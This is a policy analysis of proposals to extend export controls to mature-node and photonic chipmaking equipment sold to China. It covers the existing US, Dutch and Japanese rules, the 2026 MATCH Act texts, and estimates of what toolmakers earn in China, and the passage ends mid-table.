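# Costs of extending export controls to mature-node and photonic chipmaking equipment

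## What are mature-node and photonic chipmaking tools, and which are already controlled?

Chipmaking equipment is the machinery that factories, called fabs, use to turn silicon wafers into chips. Five companies supply most of it: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated all five in 2025 and put their combined share of the world market at 80 to 85 percent. Since 2022 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments have restricted what these companies may sell to China, mainly machines for making the most advanced chips, the kind that train and run AI models. Some American lawmakers and analysts want to extend the restrictions to machines for making older kinds of chips and photonic chips, which work with light. The MATCH Act, a 2026 bill, would extend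 them to machines for older kinds of chips.

The cost of extending export controls depends first on which sales are already restricted. Whether a sale is legal can depend on the machine, the buyer, what the buyer makes, and the country the machine ships from.

### The path of a wafer

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Most of these steps form one loop that the fab repeats for each layer of the chip.

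The loop starts with deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of metal, silicon or insulator over the wafer. Applied Materials is the largest supplier of deposition tools and also sells in most other segments, though not in lithography. A machine called a track then coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. Nearly all tracks come from Tokyo Electron. In lithography, a scanner projects the circuit pattern through a mask onto the resist. ASML has about 83 percent of this market by the Select Committee's count, but its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon keep a significant share of sales of machines for older chips. The track then develops the resist, and an etching tool, most often made by Lam, removes the film that the resist leaves bare. Cleaning tools strip the residue. Another Japanese company, Screen, leads this segment, and its competitors include Tokyo Electron and Lam. Inspection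 tools, KLA's speciality, find defects and measure whether the new layer lines up with the one below.

Many single machines cost $5–10 million, but the most expensive lithography machines cost nearly $400 million, and equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, by IAPS's figures. The most expensive machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and only ASML makes them. An older type of lithography machine uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, at 193 or 248 nm. Some DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer patterns. The rest are called "dry" machines.

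### Nodes, and why a tool does not have one

A process node is a label for a generation of chip manufacturing, such as 28 nm or 5 nm. A smaller number means denser circuits. The number once matched a dimension on the chip and no longer does, so it is only a rough guide. The Select Committee sorts chips into three classes:

| Class | Logic (processors) | NAND flash memory | DRAM memory |
|---|---|---|---|
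| Advanced | 16/14 nm and below | 128 layers or more | roughly 18 nm and below |
| Foundational | above 16/14 nm, up to 40 nm | – | – |
| Legacy | above 40 nm | fewer than 128 layers | above 18 nm |

"Mature node" here covers both the foundational and legacy classes of logic chips, meaning all those made on processes older than 16/14 nm, where US controls on advanced logic begin. These chips go into cars, factory machinery, consumer devices and weapons, where durability and price often matter more than transistor density.

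A chipmaking tool isn't tied to a single node, so the term "28 nm tool" can mislead. A good etcher, which removes material, can be used for several generations of chip. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), includes a passage in which the research firm SemiAnalysis argues that most deposition, etching, cleaning and measuring tools for 7 nm and even 5 nm production could plausibly work on a 28 nm line as well. CSIS calls such tools "node-agnostic".

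The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, ran into this problem with its first big equipment rule, in October 2022. One entry covered machines capable of filling gaps with cobalt or tungsten almost without voids. A commenter objected that fabs had been depositing tungsten at 90 nm and above for more than two decades, so the entry covered old technology too. In its revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) specified the tungsten processes more narrowly and based the control on what a machine is *designed for* rather than what it is *capable of*. This helps at the margin, but not with machines designed for both old and new chips.

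Lithography looks like an exception, because optics put a hard limit on what a single exposure can print. The finest feature is about

*R = k × λ / NA*

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and k is a factor that cannot go below 0.25 for dense lines in one exposure. An immersion machine with λ = 193 nm and NA = 1.35 gets down to about 36 nm. A dry machine at the same wavelength, with NA = 0.93, stops at about 52 nm.

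The finest lines on a 7 nm chip are around 20 nm wide, which is too fine for an immersion DUV machine to print in a single exposure. Chipmakers get around this limit with multipatterning. In its simplest form, they split a dense pattern between two masks, print and etch every other line, then print the missing lines in the gaps. Each exposure stays within the optical limit, but the finished pattern is twice as dense. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes its 7 nm chips this way, and CSIS notes that these include AI chips for Huawei.

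Multipatterning requires the second pattern to land almost exactly on the first. Every extra exposure also needs its own rounds of deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection, which take machine time and can introduce defects. A fab that relies on multipatterning therefore needs more of the ordinary tools, as well as a scanner that aligns well. The alignment error is called overlay, and regulators use it to distinguish between DUV machines. The Dutch rule, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), published in the Staatscourant, the country's official gazette, covers DUV scanners that can resolve 45 nm or less by the formula above, with k set at 0.25, and then sorts them by overlay. It does not mention nodes. By the arithmetic above, the 45 nm test covers immersion machines but not dry ones.

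A photonic chip guides, modulates and detects light, while an ordinary chip switches electric currents. Photonic chips are used mostly to carry data, and in some designs to compute. Manufacturers make silicon photonic chips largely with the same equipment as mature-node chips, so existing controls apply to the tools for both in much the same way.

### How the controls work

Export controls that newspapers call bans are nearly always licence requirements. The exporter has to apply for a licence, and the government announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it normally refuses them. The announced policy can matter more than the requirement itself. When the United States blacklisted SMIC in 2020, it adopted a permissive licensing policy, and the Select Committee found that BIS kept granting licences for chipmaking equipment afterwards.

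Under a countrywide control, exporters need a licence to ship a particular kind of machine to any buyer in China. The United States applies such controls to more than three dozen kinds of tool that are useful only for advanced chips. This is the easiest kind of control to apply, because the exporter needs to know only what the machine is and where it is going.

An entity-based control applies to particular buyers. The main one is the Entity List, BIS's list of companies it regards as a threat to US security or foreign policy. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed company almost anything under US jurisdiction, including ordinary equipment. Node-agnostic tools are mostly controlled this way.

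End-use rules depend on what the buyer will do with the machine. An exporter who knows that a fab makes advanced chips needs a licence to supply it, whether or not the fab's owner is on a list, and similar rules apply to supplying companies in China that develop chipmaking tools. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes this knowledge standard as limiting companies' liability for where their exports end up.

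American law also bars "US persons" (citizens, residents and companies) from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, even when the goods involved are not American. This can hurt a fab as much as a ban on new machines, because it also covers servicing the tools the fab already has.

These controls would achieve little if China could buy the same machines from Dutch or Japanese firms, so the United States also claims jurisdiction over some goods made abroad. Under the minimum-US-content (*de minimis*) rule, a foreign product falls under US controls if American content exceeds a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. For some items the threshold is zero, so a single American part is enough. The foreign direct product rule goes further, covering goods made abroad *with* American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain nothing American. The December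 2024 version can apply to any chipmaking tool that contains one chip from a production line with American machines. CSIS notes that this could in principle cover every chipmaking tool in the world.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a multilateral forum for such controls, with more than forty member states. It works by consensus and Russia is a member, so almost all new controls since 2022 have come from the United States alone or from agreements between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

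### The rules since 2022

The first important step came in 2019, when the Trump administration quietly persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China. ASML has never shipped one there.

On 7 October 2022 BIS issued the rule that later rules build on. It put a new group of tools for advanced chips under countrywide control, added the end-use rules for advanced fabs and for Chinese toolmaking, and restricted US persons. BIS called this "a scalpel approach", but many companies that commented on the rule complained that it was too broad. Others warned that a unilateral control would encourage foreign firms to design American parts out of their products.

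The October 2023 revision added more types of tool and extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to other countries under US arms embargoes. It also set a zero threshold for US content in certain mid-range immersion scanners, a change aimed at ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) says the US claimed control over these scanners because they contain some US parts. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) described the restriction as applying to a limited number of advanced production sites.

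By then the Dutch had begun licensing the more advanced machines themselves. The Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), in force from 1 September 2023, required licences for immersion scanners from the NXT:2000i upward, and ASML told Chinese customers not to expect deliveries from 2024. ASML now had to satisfy two licensing systems, and members of the Dutch parliament asked what US control over the less advanced models meant for the country's sovereignty. The government resolved this in September 2024 by adding scanners with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm to its own list. Under an exception in the US rules, the Dutch licence then replaced the American one, as ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explained. ASML called this a technical change and kept its financial forecasts the same.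 The government expected nine licence applications at first and about five a year after that.

The next US package, on 2 December 2024, was the broadest. It added countrywide controls on equipment for making high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in quantity. It also lengthened the list of node-agnostic tools that selected Chinese companies cannot receive without a licence. The stated aim of controlling many of these tools was to make multipatterning harder. BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List and issued the two new foreign direct product rules. One supports the countrywide controls on advanced tools, while the other covers a much longer list of equipment but applies only to certain Chinese fabs and companies.

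Thirty-three countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and most of the EU, are exempt from those product rules, but South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not. The exemption applies to goods shipped from an exempt country, so Tokyo Electron can export a machine from Japan under Japanese rules but would need an American licence to ship the same machine from Malaysia.

Japan's system resembles the Dutch one. Since July 2023 it has required licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Select Committee regards the Japanese and Dutch countrywide controls as similar to the American ones. Both governments also restrict some tools for some end users, but unlike the United States, neither has cut listed companies off from tools and services generally.

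The Dutch list has kept growing. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) widened it in January 2025, and in November of that year the finer-overlay immersion scanners moved onto the EU's common list. The remaining national list, in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), covers scanners but also several deposition and cleaning tools, inspection systems that find defects of 21 nm or less, specially designed parts, and any equipment that would raise a controlled scanner's output by 1 percent or more. A Chinese fab that already owns an NXT:1980i therefore cannot freely buy upgrades that would make it perform like a faster model.

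### What China could still buy in late 2026

American policy has both tightened and loosened since the end of 2024. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which would automatically extend Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed company. BIS suspended the rule within weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. More than 100 other Chinese companies, including CXMT, the country's leading DRAM maker, have been awaiting listing since 2025. The administration has held those listings back, according to a Reuters report that TechNews' *DeepSeek、長鑫存儲逃過一劫？* (2026) relayed in June.

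Whether CXMT counts as restricted can depend heavily on a definition. The Select Committee counts it as restricted because the end-use rules cover any fab that makes advanced memory. But the Congressional Research Service describes it as able to buy American equipment, and mentions reports that the company recalculated the features of its chips to fall below the 2022 thresholds. Both can be right, depending on the CXMT production line and what its suppliers know about it.

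The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tightened other controls through "is-informed" letters, which tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for particular shipments, with no public rulemaking. Freifeld reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Commerce had sent such letters to several toolmakers, believed to include Lam, Applied Materials and KLA, to stop some shipments to two fabs of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. One of them, Fab 6 in Shanghai, is advertised as offering 28 and 22 nm technology, and Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali had been developing a 7 nm process there. BIS's large November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns AI chips and data centres, not chipmaking tools.

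For a Chinese buyer, the result looks roughly like this:

| Equipment | Unlisted fab making only mature-node chips | Listed company, or fab making advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | No | No |
| Immersion DUV, NXT:2000i and later | No, in practice | No |
| Immersion DUV, NXT:1970i and 1980i | Yes, with a Dutch licence | Doubtful |
| Dry DUV lithography | Yes | Often, from Dutch or Japanese makers |
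| Other tools useful only for advanced chips | No, in practice | No |
| Node-agnostic and older tools | Yes, mostly without a licence | From US makers only with a licence; from Dutch and Japanese makers, if their governments' rules allow |

Wider controls would affect the sales in the middle column, which are large. The Select Committee found that ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024, and most of its dry ones in both 2023 and 2024. American engineers may likewise service the tools in an ordinary mature-node fab, but need a licence to do so in an advanced one. A fab that makes only photonic chips would normally fall in the middle column too, whatever scanner it uses, because it produces no advanced logic or memory.

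## What wider controls have been proposed, and what are they for?

An unlisted Chinese fab that makes only mature-node chips can still buy most of the equipment it needs. Proposals for wider controls range from ending sales of one kind of lithography machine to covering most of the tools in a modern fab.

### From one kind of machine to most of the fab

The narrowest proposal concerns immersion DUV scanners, which SMIC uses to make its 7 nm chips. Chinese mature-node fabs can still get two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, with a Dutch licence. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres propose a presumption of denial for sales to any buyer in China of lithography machines that perform above a set threshold. Regulators would define the threshold by wavelength, lens aperture, overlay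 and immersion. Fedasiuk and Torres expect this to spare some DUV machines. It probably wouldn't spare many immersion machines, since they worry most about the NXT:1980i series, which is also the one Chinese fabs mostly buy.

A ban on immersion scanners would hurt fabs that make 28 nm chips, because the finest layers of those chips require immersion. It would have little effect on fabs that make 90 nm chips on dry scanners.

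A wider approach would extend controls to every fab owned by certain Chinese companies, whatever the fab makes. SMIC makes mature chips as well as advanced ones, so cutting off the whole company would affect a lot of ordinary production. The House Select Committee on the CCP recommended a similar approach in October 2025. It wants the United States to stop all sales of allied equipment to companies on U.S. restricted lists, using the foreign direct product rule if the allies won't act themselves.

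The same report's second, broader recommendation is a countrywide control on any equipment useful for making advanced or foundational chips (from 40 nm down), along with components and consumables. This would include every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, the size most modern fabs use; many older fabs use 200 mm wafers. Wafer size is a convenient test for regulators because exporters can read it off a machine's specification without knowing anything about the buyer. But it matches the committee's own categories poorly, because fabs also make many chips older than 40 nm on 300 mm wafers, and some make silicon photonic chips on them. A rule intended for foundational chips would therefore also restrict equipment for a good deal of legacy and photonic production.

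The final step would be to control all chipmaking equipment for all Chinese buyers. Neither the Select Committee nor the bills before Congress go that far, though the committee's recommendations together come fairly close. Under them, an unlisted Chinese fab could still buy 200 mm tools that aren't chokepoints (tools China cannot get elsewhere), but the seller would have to deal directly with the final user, notify BIS and fit the tool with location tracking. The committee would also bar fabs anywhere in the world from using Chinese tools alongside American or allied ones, which would extend the policy to chipmakers with no business in China.

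### The MATCH Act as introduced

Most of the political effort has gone into a bill that falls between these positions. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington State, introduced the *MATCH Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April with ten co-sponsors from both parties, and a Senate version followed within days. The bill has one rule about machines and another about fabs.

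The rule about machines is a countrywide control. It applies to any type of equipment or component that no "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba) makes both in large quantities and to a standard comparable with the global market leader's product. Officials would review the market each year and draw up the list. Some tools would go on it regardless:

- everything already under countrywide control;
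- all immersion DUV scanners, whatever their overlay;
- cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at low temperature, mainly for flash memory;
- cobalt deposition tools;
- deposition and etching tools for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between stacked chips.

Officials would also have to presume that three entries on the US control list belonged there. One of these, 3B993, covers many of the node-agnostic tools that currently need a licence only for selected Chinese buyers.

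The comparability test is based on the idea that a ban achieves little if the buyer can get an equally good machine at home. The test would leave out many older tools. Chinese toolmakers supplied 14 percent of their home market in 2023, up from 6 percent in 2020, according to the Select Committee's report, and they have gained mostly outside lithography. If a Chinese cleaning tool matched the best foreign one and sold in volume, that type of tool would come off the list unless another provision of the bill kept it on.

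But the test doesn't exempt tools just because they are old. The committee found that China had yet to produce a commercially viable DUV machine of any kind. On that evidence, officials could add dry scanners to the list, even though the bill doesn't mention them. Comparing Chinese tools with the market leader also sets a high standard, since a tool might be good enough for a 65 nm line and still fall well short of the best product on sale.

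The rule about fabs would deny a "covered facility" practically any item that the United States can bring under its jurisdiction, including foreign products with a single American part or a chip made with American technology. Covered facilities would include any fab in China that makes advanced chips, and any facility that SMIC, CXMT, the flash-memory maker YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong has ever owned or controlled. The definition also extends to Chinese toolmakers, and to companies that have joint ventures or research agreements with any of these firms.

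This brings mature-node fabs back under the controls. Under the bill, an SMIC fab making 65 nm chips could not buy ordinary deposition and cleaning tools, although an independent Chinese company making the same chips still could. The restriction would still apply if SMIC sold the fab. Read literally, the clause on research agreements could also cover a foreign chipmaker that once worked with a Chinese toolmaker, if their agreement is still in force.

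None of these proposals mentions photonic chips, but a photonic fab would lose access to equipment if it belonged to a covered company or tried to buy a covered tool, such as an immersion scanner.

The bill would also have banned servicing, including installation, repairs, software updates and remote troubleshooting. The ban would have applied to every item in a covered facility and, through the countrywide rule, to listed machines elsewhere in China. It could therefore have affected an independent mature-node fab that had legally bought an immersion scanner.

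Foreign companies' existing fabs in China, such as Samsung's flash-memory plant in Xi'an, are exempt from the countrywide rule as long as the owner is based outside the countries of concern and still operates the fab. A new foreign-owned fab would not be exempt.

The bill gave allied governments 150 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect. Officials could extend this once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. After that, the United States would have to impose the controls itself on equipment from any ally that hadn't complied, either by claiming jurisdiction over the machines or by restricting the American components inside them. If the ally later adopted matching rules, officials could lift the American ones. The Act would expire after five years.

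### From April to December 2026

The bill soon became narrower. On 20 April Baumgartner offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). In June Baumgartner offered a further version for inclusion in the House's annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The main provisions compare as follows:

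| | Introduced, 2 April | Substitute, 20 April | Defence bill amendment, 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Chinese tools must match | The global leader's product, on the day the Act passes | The global leader's product, with no fixed date | The product sold by the US and allied countries |
| Immersion DUV scanners | All | All, through a control-list entry | All, through a control-list entry |
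| Cryogenic etching tools | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Companies with all fabs covered | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, and their affiliates and partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if under US end-user or end-use controls on 1 January 2026 | As in the substitute |
| Chinese toolmakers | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Equipment licences | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
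| Servicing | Denial | Licence required | Licence required |

For mature-node fabs, two of the April changes matter most. The substitute dropped Huawei and Hua Hong from the company-wide rule, so a Hua Hong fab would be covered only if it made advanced chips. It also kept only the lithography part of entry 3B993, so the other node-agnostic tools in that entry are no longer presumed to belong under countrywide control. Immersion scanners appear to remain covered without exception, because the text refers to the lithography entry but removes one of its technical limits.

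SMIC's mature-node fabs remain covered in both later versions. CXMT is less certain, because its coverage depends on whether its production counts as advanced.

Removing cryogenic etching tools from the list of named tools doesn't necessarily make them freely available. They could still qualify for control under the comparability test, and a fab making advanced flash memory would be covered anyway. But officials would have to reach their own conclusion about Chinese competitors instead of following an instruction from Congress.

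The rewritten comparability test could also shrink the list over time. The original bill required officials to compare Chinese and foreign tools as they stood when the Act passed, so later Chinese progress wouldn't count. Both later versions drop that date. If a Chinese company began making a comparable etcher in volume in 2028, the annual review could remove foreign etchers of that type from the list, except where the text lists them outright.

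The servicing provision is less clear than its entry in the table. The later texts require a licence but don't directly specify how officials should treat applications. One reporting clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", and it comes immediately after a clause about the presumption of denial for equipment. That could mean that officials should normally refuse servicing too, or only that American and allied officials should apply the same test. Under the first reading, fabs that depend on ASML's engineers could lose that support.

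While Congress was rewriting the MATCH Act, the Commerce Department took narrower action with the April letters on Hua Hong. The letters applied only to some shipments to two fabs, whereas the original bill would have covered every Hua Hong fab, nearly every item and allied suppliers. The letters are also much easier to reverse than a statute, since the department can withdraw them without a vote.

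The MATCH Act's best chance of passing in 2026 has been as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. By mid-July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a version. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, cites several people who said senators would add the measure to their defence bill, along with two bills about AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The Chinese embassy rejected the plan within days, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

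In late August three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, wrote to House leaders asking them to keep all three chip measures in the final bill. Semafor, which first reported the letter, noted that the White House opposed the measures. In November the Dutch government also objected, calling the MATCH Act's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

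Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass Defence Bill* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the measures needed to join the package. The version it described gives allies 150 days, as in the original bill, but negotiators had softened the servicing ban so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China.

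The House texts had already made that change in April, so the negotiators were probably working from a Senate version closer to the original. If so, the final bill might also put Huawei and Hua Hong back under the company-wide rule, which would greatly increase its effect on mature-node production. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

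### The case for wider controls

Supporters mainly argue that controls meant to stop advanced chips don't stop the machines that make them. China made 7 nm chips using immersion DUV instead of EUV, and SMIC is developing a 5 nm process that does the same. Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that this process costs 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, with yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) as low as 20 percent. These figures come from a March 2025 technology news item, published before SMIC had finished developing the process, so they are at best a rough guide.

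They also suggest that the existing controls greatly raise SMIC's costs. If the 40 to 50 percent refers to a processed wafer and a competitor's yield is 80 percent, SMIC gets one working chip for every four the competitor gets, and each costs about six times as much. Supporters reply that Beijing is willing to pay. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that SMIC and Huawei have absorbed the cost so far, and that what matters for AI is how many chips they can make.

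AEI bases its estimate on ASML's sales of immersion scanners. ASML shipped 129 of them worldwide in 2024, and about 70 percent, or roughly 90, went to China. Each can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, which comes to 2.4 million exposures a year. Since a 7 nm wafer needs dozens of exposures, AEI concludes that these 90 machines could support several million 7 nm-class wafers.

The figure of 2.4 million is an upper limit, because it assumes that a scanner runs at that speed for every hour of the year. The conclusion also assumes that Chinese fabs use all the machines for 7 nm chips, when many went to fabs that make mature chips. But even a small part of the capacity would meet Huawei's needs. Its reported target for 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies (the individual pieces cut from a wafer), and a wafer holds dozens of them.

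That supports the argument that immersion machines are dangerous, but it weakens the case for banning sales of new ones. If China's existing scanners can already meet Huawei's target, as Fedasiuk and Torres believe, then stopping further sales would limit growth some years from now but do little about current production. This is why they also want to stop ASML from servicing the machines already in China, and why the change from a servicing ban to a licence matters so much. Scanners may not be the tightest constraint, however. The Select Committee cites assessments that high-bandwidth memory limits China's output of AI chips. The MATCH Act's rule on fabs could tighten that constraint if it covers CXMT.

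Supporters also argue for countrywide controls rather than lists of restricted companies. After the Dutch government restricted ASML's better immersion scanners, Chinese orders for those models fell to zero, while orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The buyers said the NXT:1980i scanners were for mature-node fabs. The committee found a similar pattern at Lam Research. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies already under restriction fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that the United States restricted later rose by about $2 billion. The committee suspects that the second group was buying in place of the first. The totals are consistent with that explanation, but they don't show whether any machines moved between companies, and the second group was also building its own fabs.

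The Select Committee considers mature chips a reason for control in themselves. Its leaders have warned that Chinese production helps supply Russia's war effort and would make Beijing less afraid of sanctions if it threatened Taiwan. The committee sees evidence that equipment controls work in the contrast between China's small share of advanced logic, where controls apply, and its rising share of foundational and legacy chips, where they mostly don't. The controls probably explain part of the difference, but advanced chips are also much harder to make, and the Chinese government has spent heavily on the whole industry.

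This second aim requires much broader controls than the first. A ban on immersion scanners would still let China expand production of most legacy chips, and the MATCH Act would let any company outside its fab rule do the same. The committee's 300 mm test would restrict that expansion, but it would also affect many more customers who have nothing to do with AI or the military.

Another argument for wider controls is fairness between toolmakers. In 2024 the three American companies sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies then under US restrictions, while ASML sold them $2.98 billion and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion. The committee wants allied companies to share the losses. The later MATCH texts reflect the same concern by barring officials from extending the deadline for allies in a way that harms American toolmakers' technological lead over allied competitors. But this is an argument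 for applying the same controls to all toolmakers, which governments could do without widening them.

The last reason for wider controls is to hedge against new kinds of hardware. Today's controls rest on the assumption that powerful AI needs chips from the most advanced nodes. If photonic processors or some other design eventually delivered comparable performance from mature-node equipment, China could build them with tools it can now buy freely. By the time this became clear, its fabs might already have all the machines they needed. Neither the MATCH Act nor the AEI paper relies on this argument. Both focus on advanced-node chips, and the AEI paper supports controls on DUV machines because SMIC already uses them to make such chips.

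Hedging against the new hardware would require something like the 300 mm rule, because nobody knows which older tools that hardware would use. Toolmakers and their customers would bear the cost immediately, to protect against something that may never happen. The protection would last only until China could make the tools itself, which may not take long for older equipment outside lithography.

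## How much do toolmakers earn in China, and how much would they lose?

The five large toolmakers sold $38 billion of equipment and services in China in their 2024 fiscal years, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, which got its data from the companies. That was 39 percent of their combined revenue and 66 percent more than they sold there in 2022. Wider controls could directly cost them at most that $38 billion in annual sales. The actual loss would be smaller because each proposal covers only some of the sales and toolmakers could sell some of the machines to other customers.

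### Sales in China by company

| Toolmaker | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $7.5 billion, 33% of revenue (fiscal 2021) | $14–15 billion together with KLA |
| KLA | $2.7 billion, 29% | see Applied Materials |
| Lam Research | $5.4 billion, 31% | $6.3 billion, 42% |
| ASML | $7–8 billion together with Tokyo Electron | about $11 billion, 36% |
| Tokyo Electron | see ASML | $5.8 billion |
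| All five | about $23 billion, 25% | $38 billion, 39% |

The first-column figures for the three American companies come from their annual reports, as collected in Rhodium Group's *Summary of Tech Controls*, an appendix to the research firm's analysis of the October 2022 rules. The 2024 figures for Lam and Tokyo Electron are calculated from the committee's data on their sales to restricted companies. The joint figures are approximate because they are calculated by subtracting the other companies' figures from the committee's totals. Fiscal years also differ, with ASML's ending in December and Lam's and KLA's in June.

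ASML and Tokyo Electron more than doubled their sales in China over these two years, while the American companies' sales there grew by about a third. The two foreign companies accounted for roughly $9 billion of the $15 billion increase.

### Why China's share rose

*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper from CSIS, found that the three American companies' sales grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024, through several rounds of controls. CSIS thinks the most likely reason is that Chinese fabs bought equipment early because they expected to lose access later. The US government had said since 2022 that it would update its rules every year, so a fab planning to expand in 2026 had good reason to order in 2024.

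In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, a smaller Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were still digesting earlier purchases. CSIS takes this to mean that many machines were sitting uninstalled. The following month, a Lam executive said customers were building up inventory.

According to Heise's *Lithography systems*, ASML said it was also working through a backlog of orders from Chinese customers it had underserved before 2022. Filling these orders differs from stockpiling because a fab may have wanted the machines for years, but both raised sales in 2023 and 2024 above the fabs' yearly needs.

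China's share also rose because customers elsewhere bought less. The committee's totals imply that the five companies' sales outside China fell from about $69 billion in 2022 to $59 billion in 2024. If those sales had held steady, China's share in 2024 would have been about 36 percent, so most of the increase came from higher sales to China. For Lam, most of the increase came from lower sales outside China, which fell from $11.8 billion to about $8.5 billion. Without that fall, its China share would have reached about 35 percent instead of 42 percent.

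### Why it has fallen since

In October 2025, ASML (2025) warned that its sales in China would fall significantly in 2026 from a very strong 2024 and 2025. On its third-quarter earnings call, the company attributed the expected decline to a shrinking backlog and an unusually high starting point, according to Statementdog's transcript and Chinese summary, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). ASML now expects China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 sales.

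The drop in China's share of ASML's sales, from 36 percent in 2024 to an expected 20 percent in 2026, mostly reflects growth elsewhere. ASML expects total sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, so 20 percent would be about €9 billion. In 2024 it sold about €10 billion in China out of €28 billion. Its sales in China would therefore fall by about an eighth in two years, while its sales in the rest of the world would nearly double, driven by demand for AI chips.

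ASML's chief financial officer said in July that sales in China would be larger than first planned, because the company had raised its forecast for total sales and still expected China to account for about 20 percent of them. The extra demand came mainly from Chinese makers of logic chips, according to 东方财富网's *ASML预计2026年中国市场净销售额占比约20%* (2026). In October its chief executive said that new fabs should support Chinese demand in 2027 and beyond, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times. So 2024 was probably a peak, though not an extreme one, at least for lithography.

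Single quarters are a poor guide to how much ASML depends on China, because China's share of its sales varies widely. China accounted for 47 percent of ASML's machine sales by value in the third quarter of 2024, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China*. The Edge Singapore reported shares of 27 percent for the second quarter of 2025 and 42 percent for the third. These shares exclude servicing, so they aren't directly comparable with the 36 percent for 2024 or the 20 percent for 2026.

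### Old chips and new, machines and servicing

Toolmakers don't report their sales by process node, and couldn't easily do so for node-agnostic tools. ASML's accounts allow a partial split because the company has never sold EUV machines to China. In the third quarter of 2025 it sold €5.6 billion of machines, including €2.1 billion of EUV machines and €3.4 billion of other machines, according to AllMind's *Q3 2025 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call* (2025). China's 42 percent share was about €2.4 billion, or around 70 percent of ASML's non-EUV machine sales that quarter.

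By the committee's unit counts, China bought 26 percent of ASML's immersion scanners in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. Its share of dry scanners rose from 36 to 52 to 64 percent over the same years. Dry scanners are a fair proxy for mature-node production, but immersion scanners aren't, because fabs use them for both 7 nm and 28 nm chips.

Spending by fab gives another rough split. Rhodium used data from SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, to divide China's equipment spending at 22 nm:

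| | 2021 | 2022 (expected) | 2023 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
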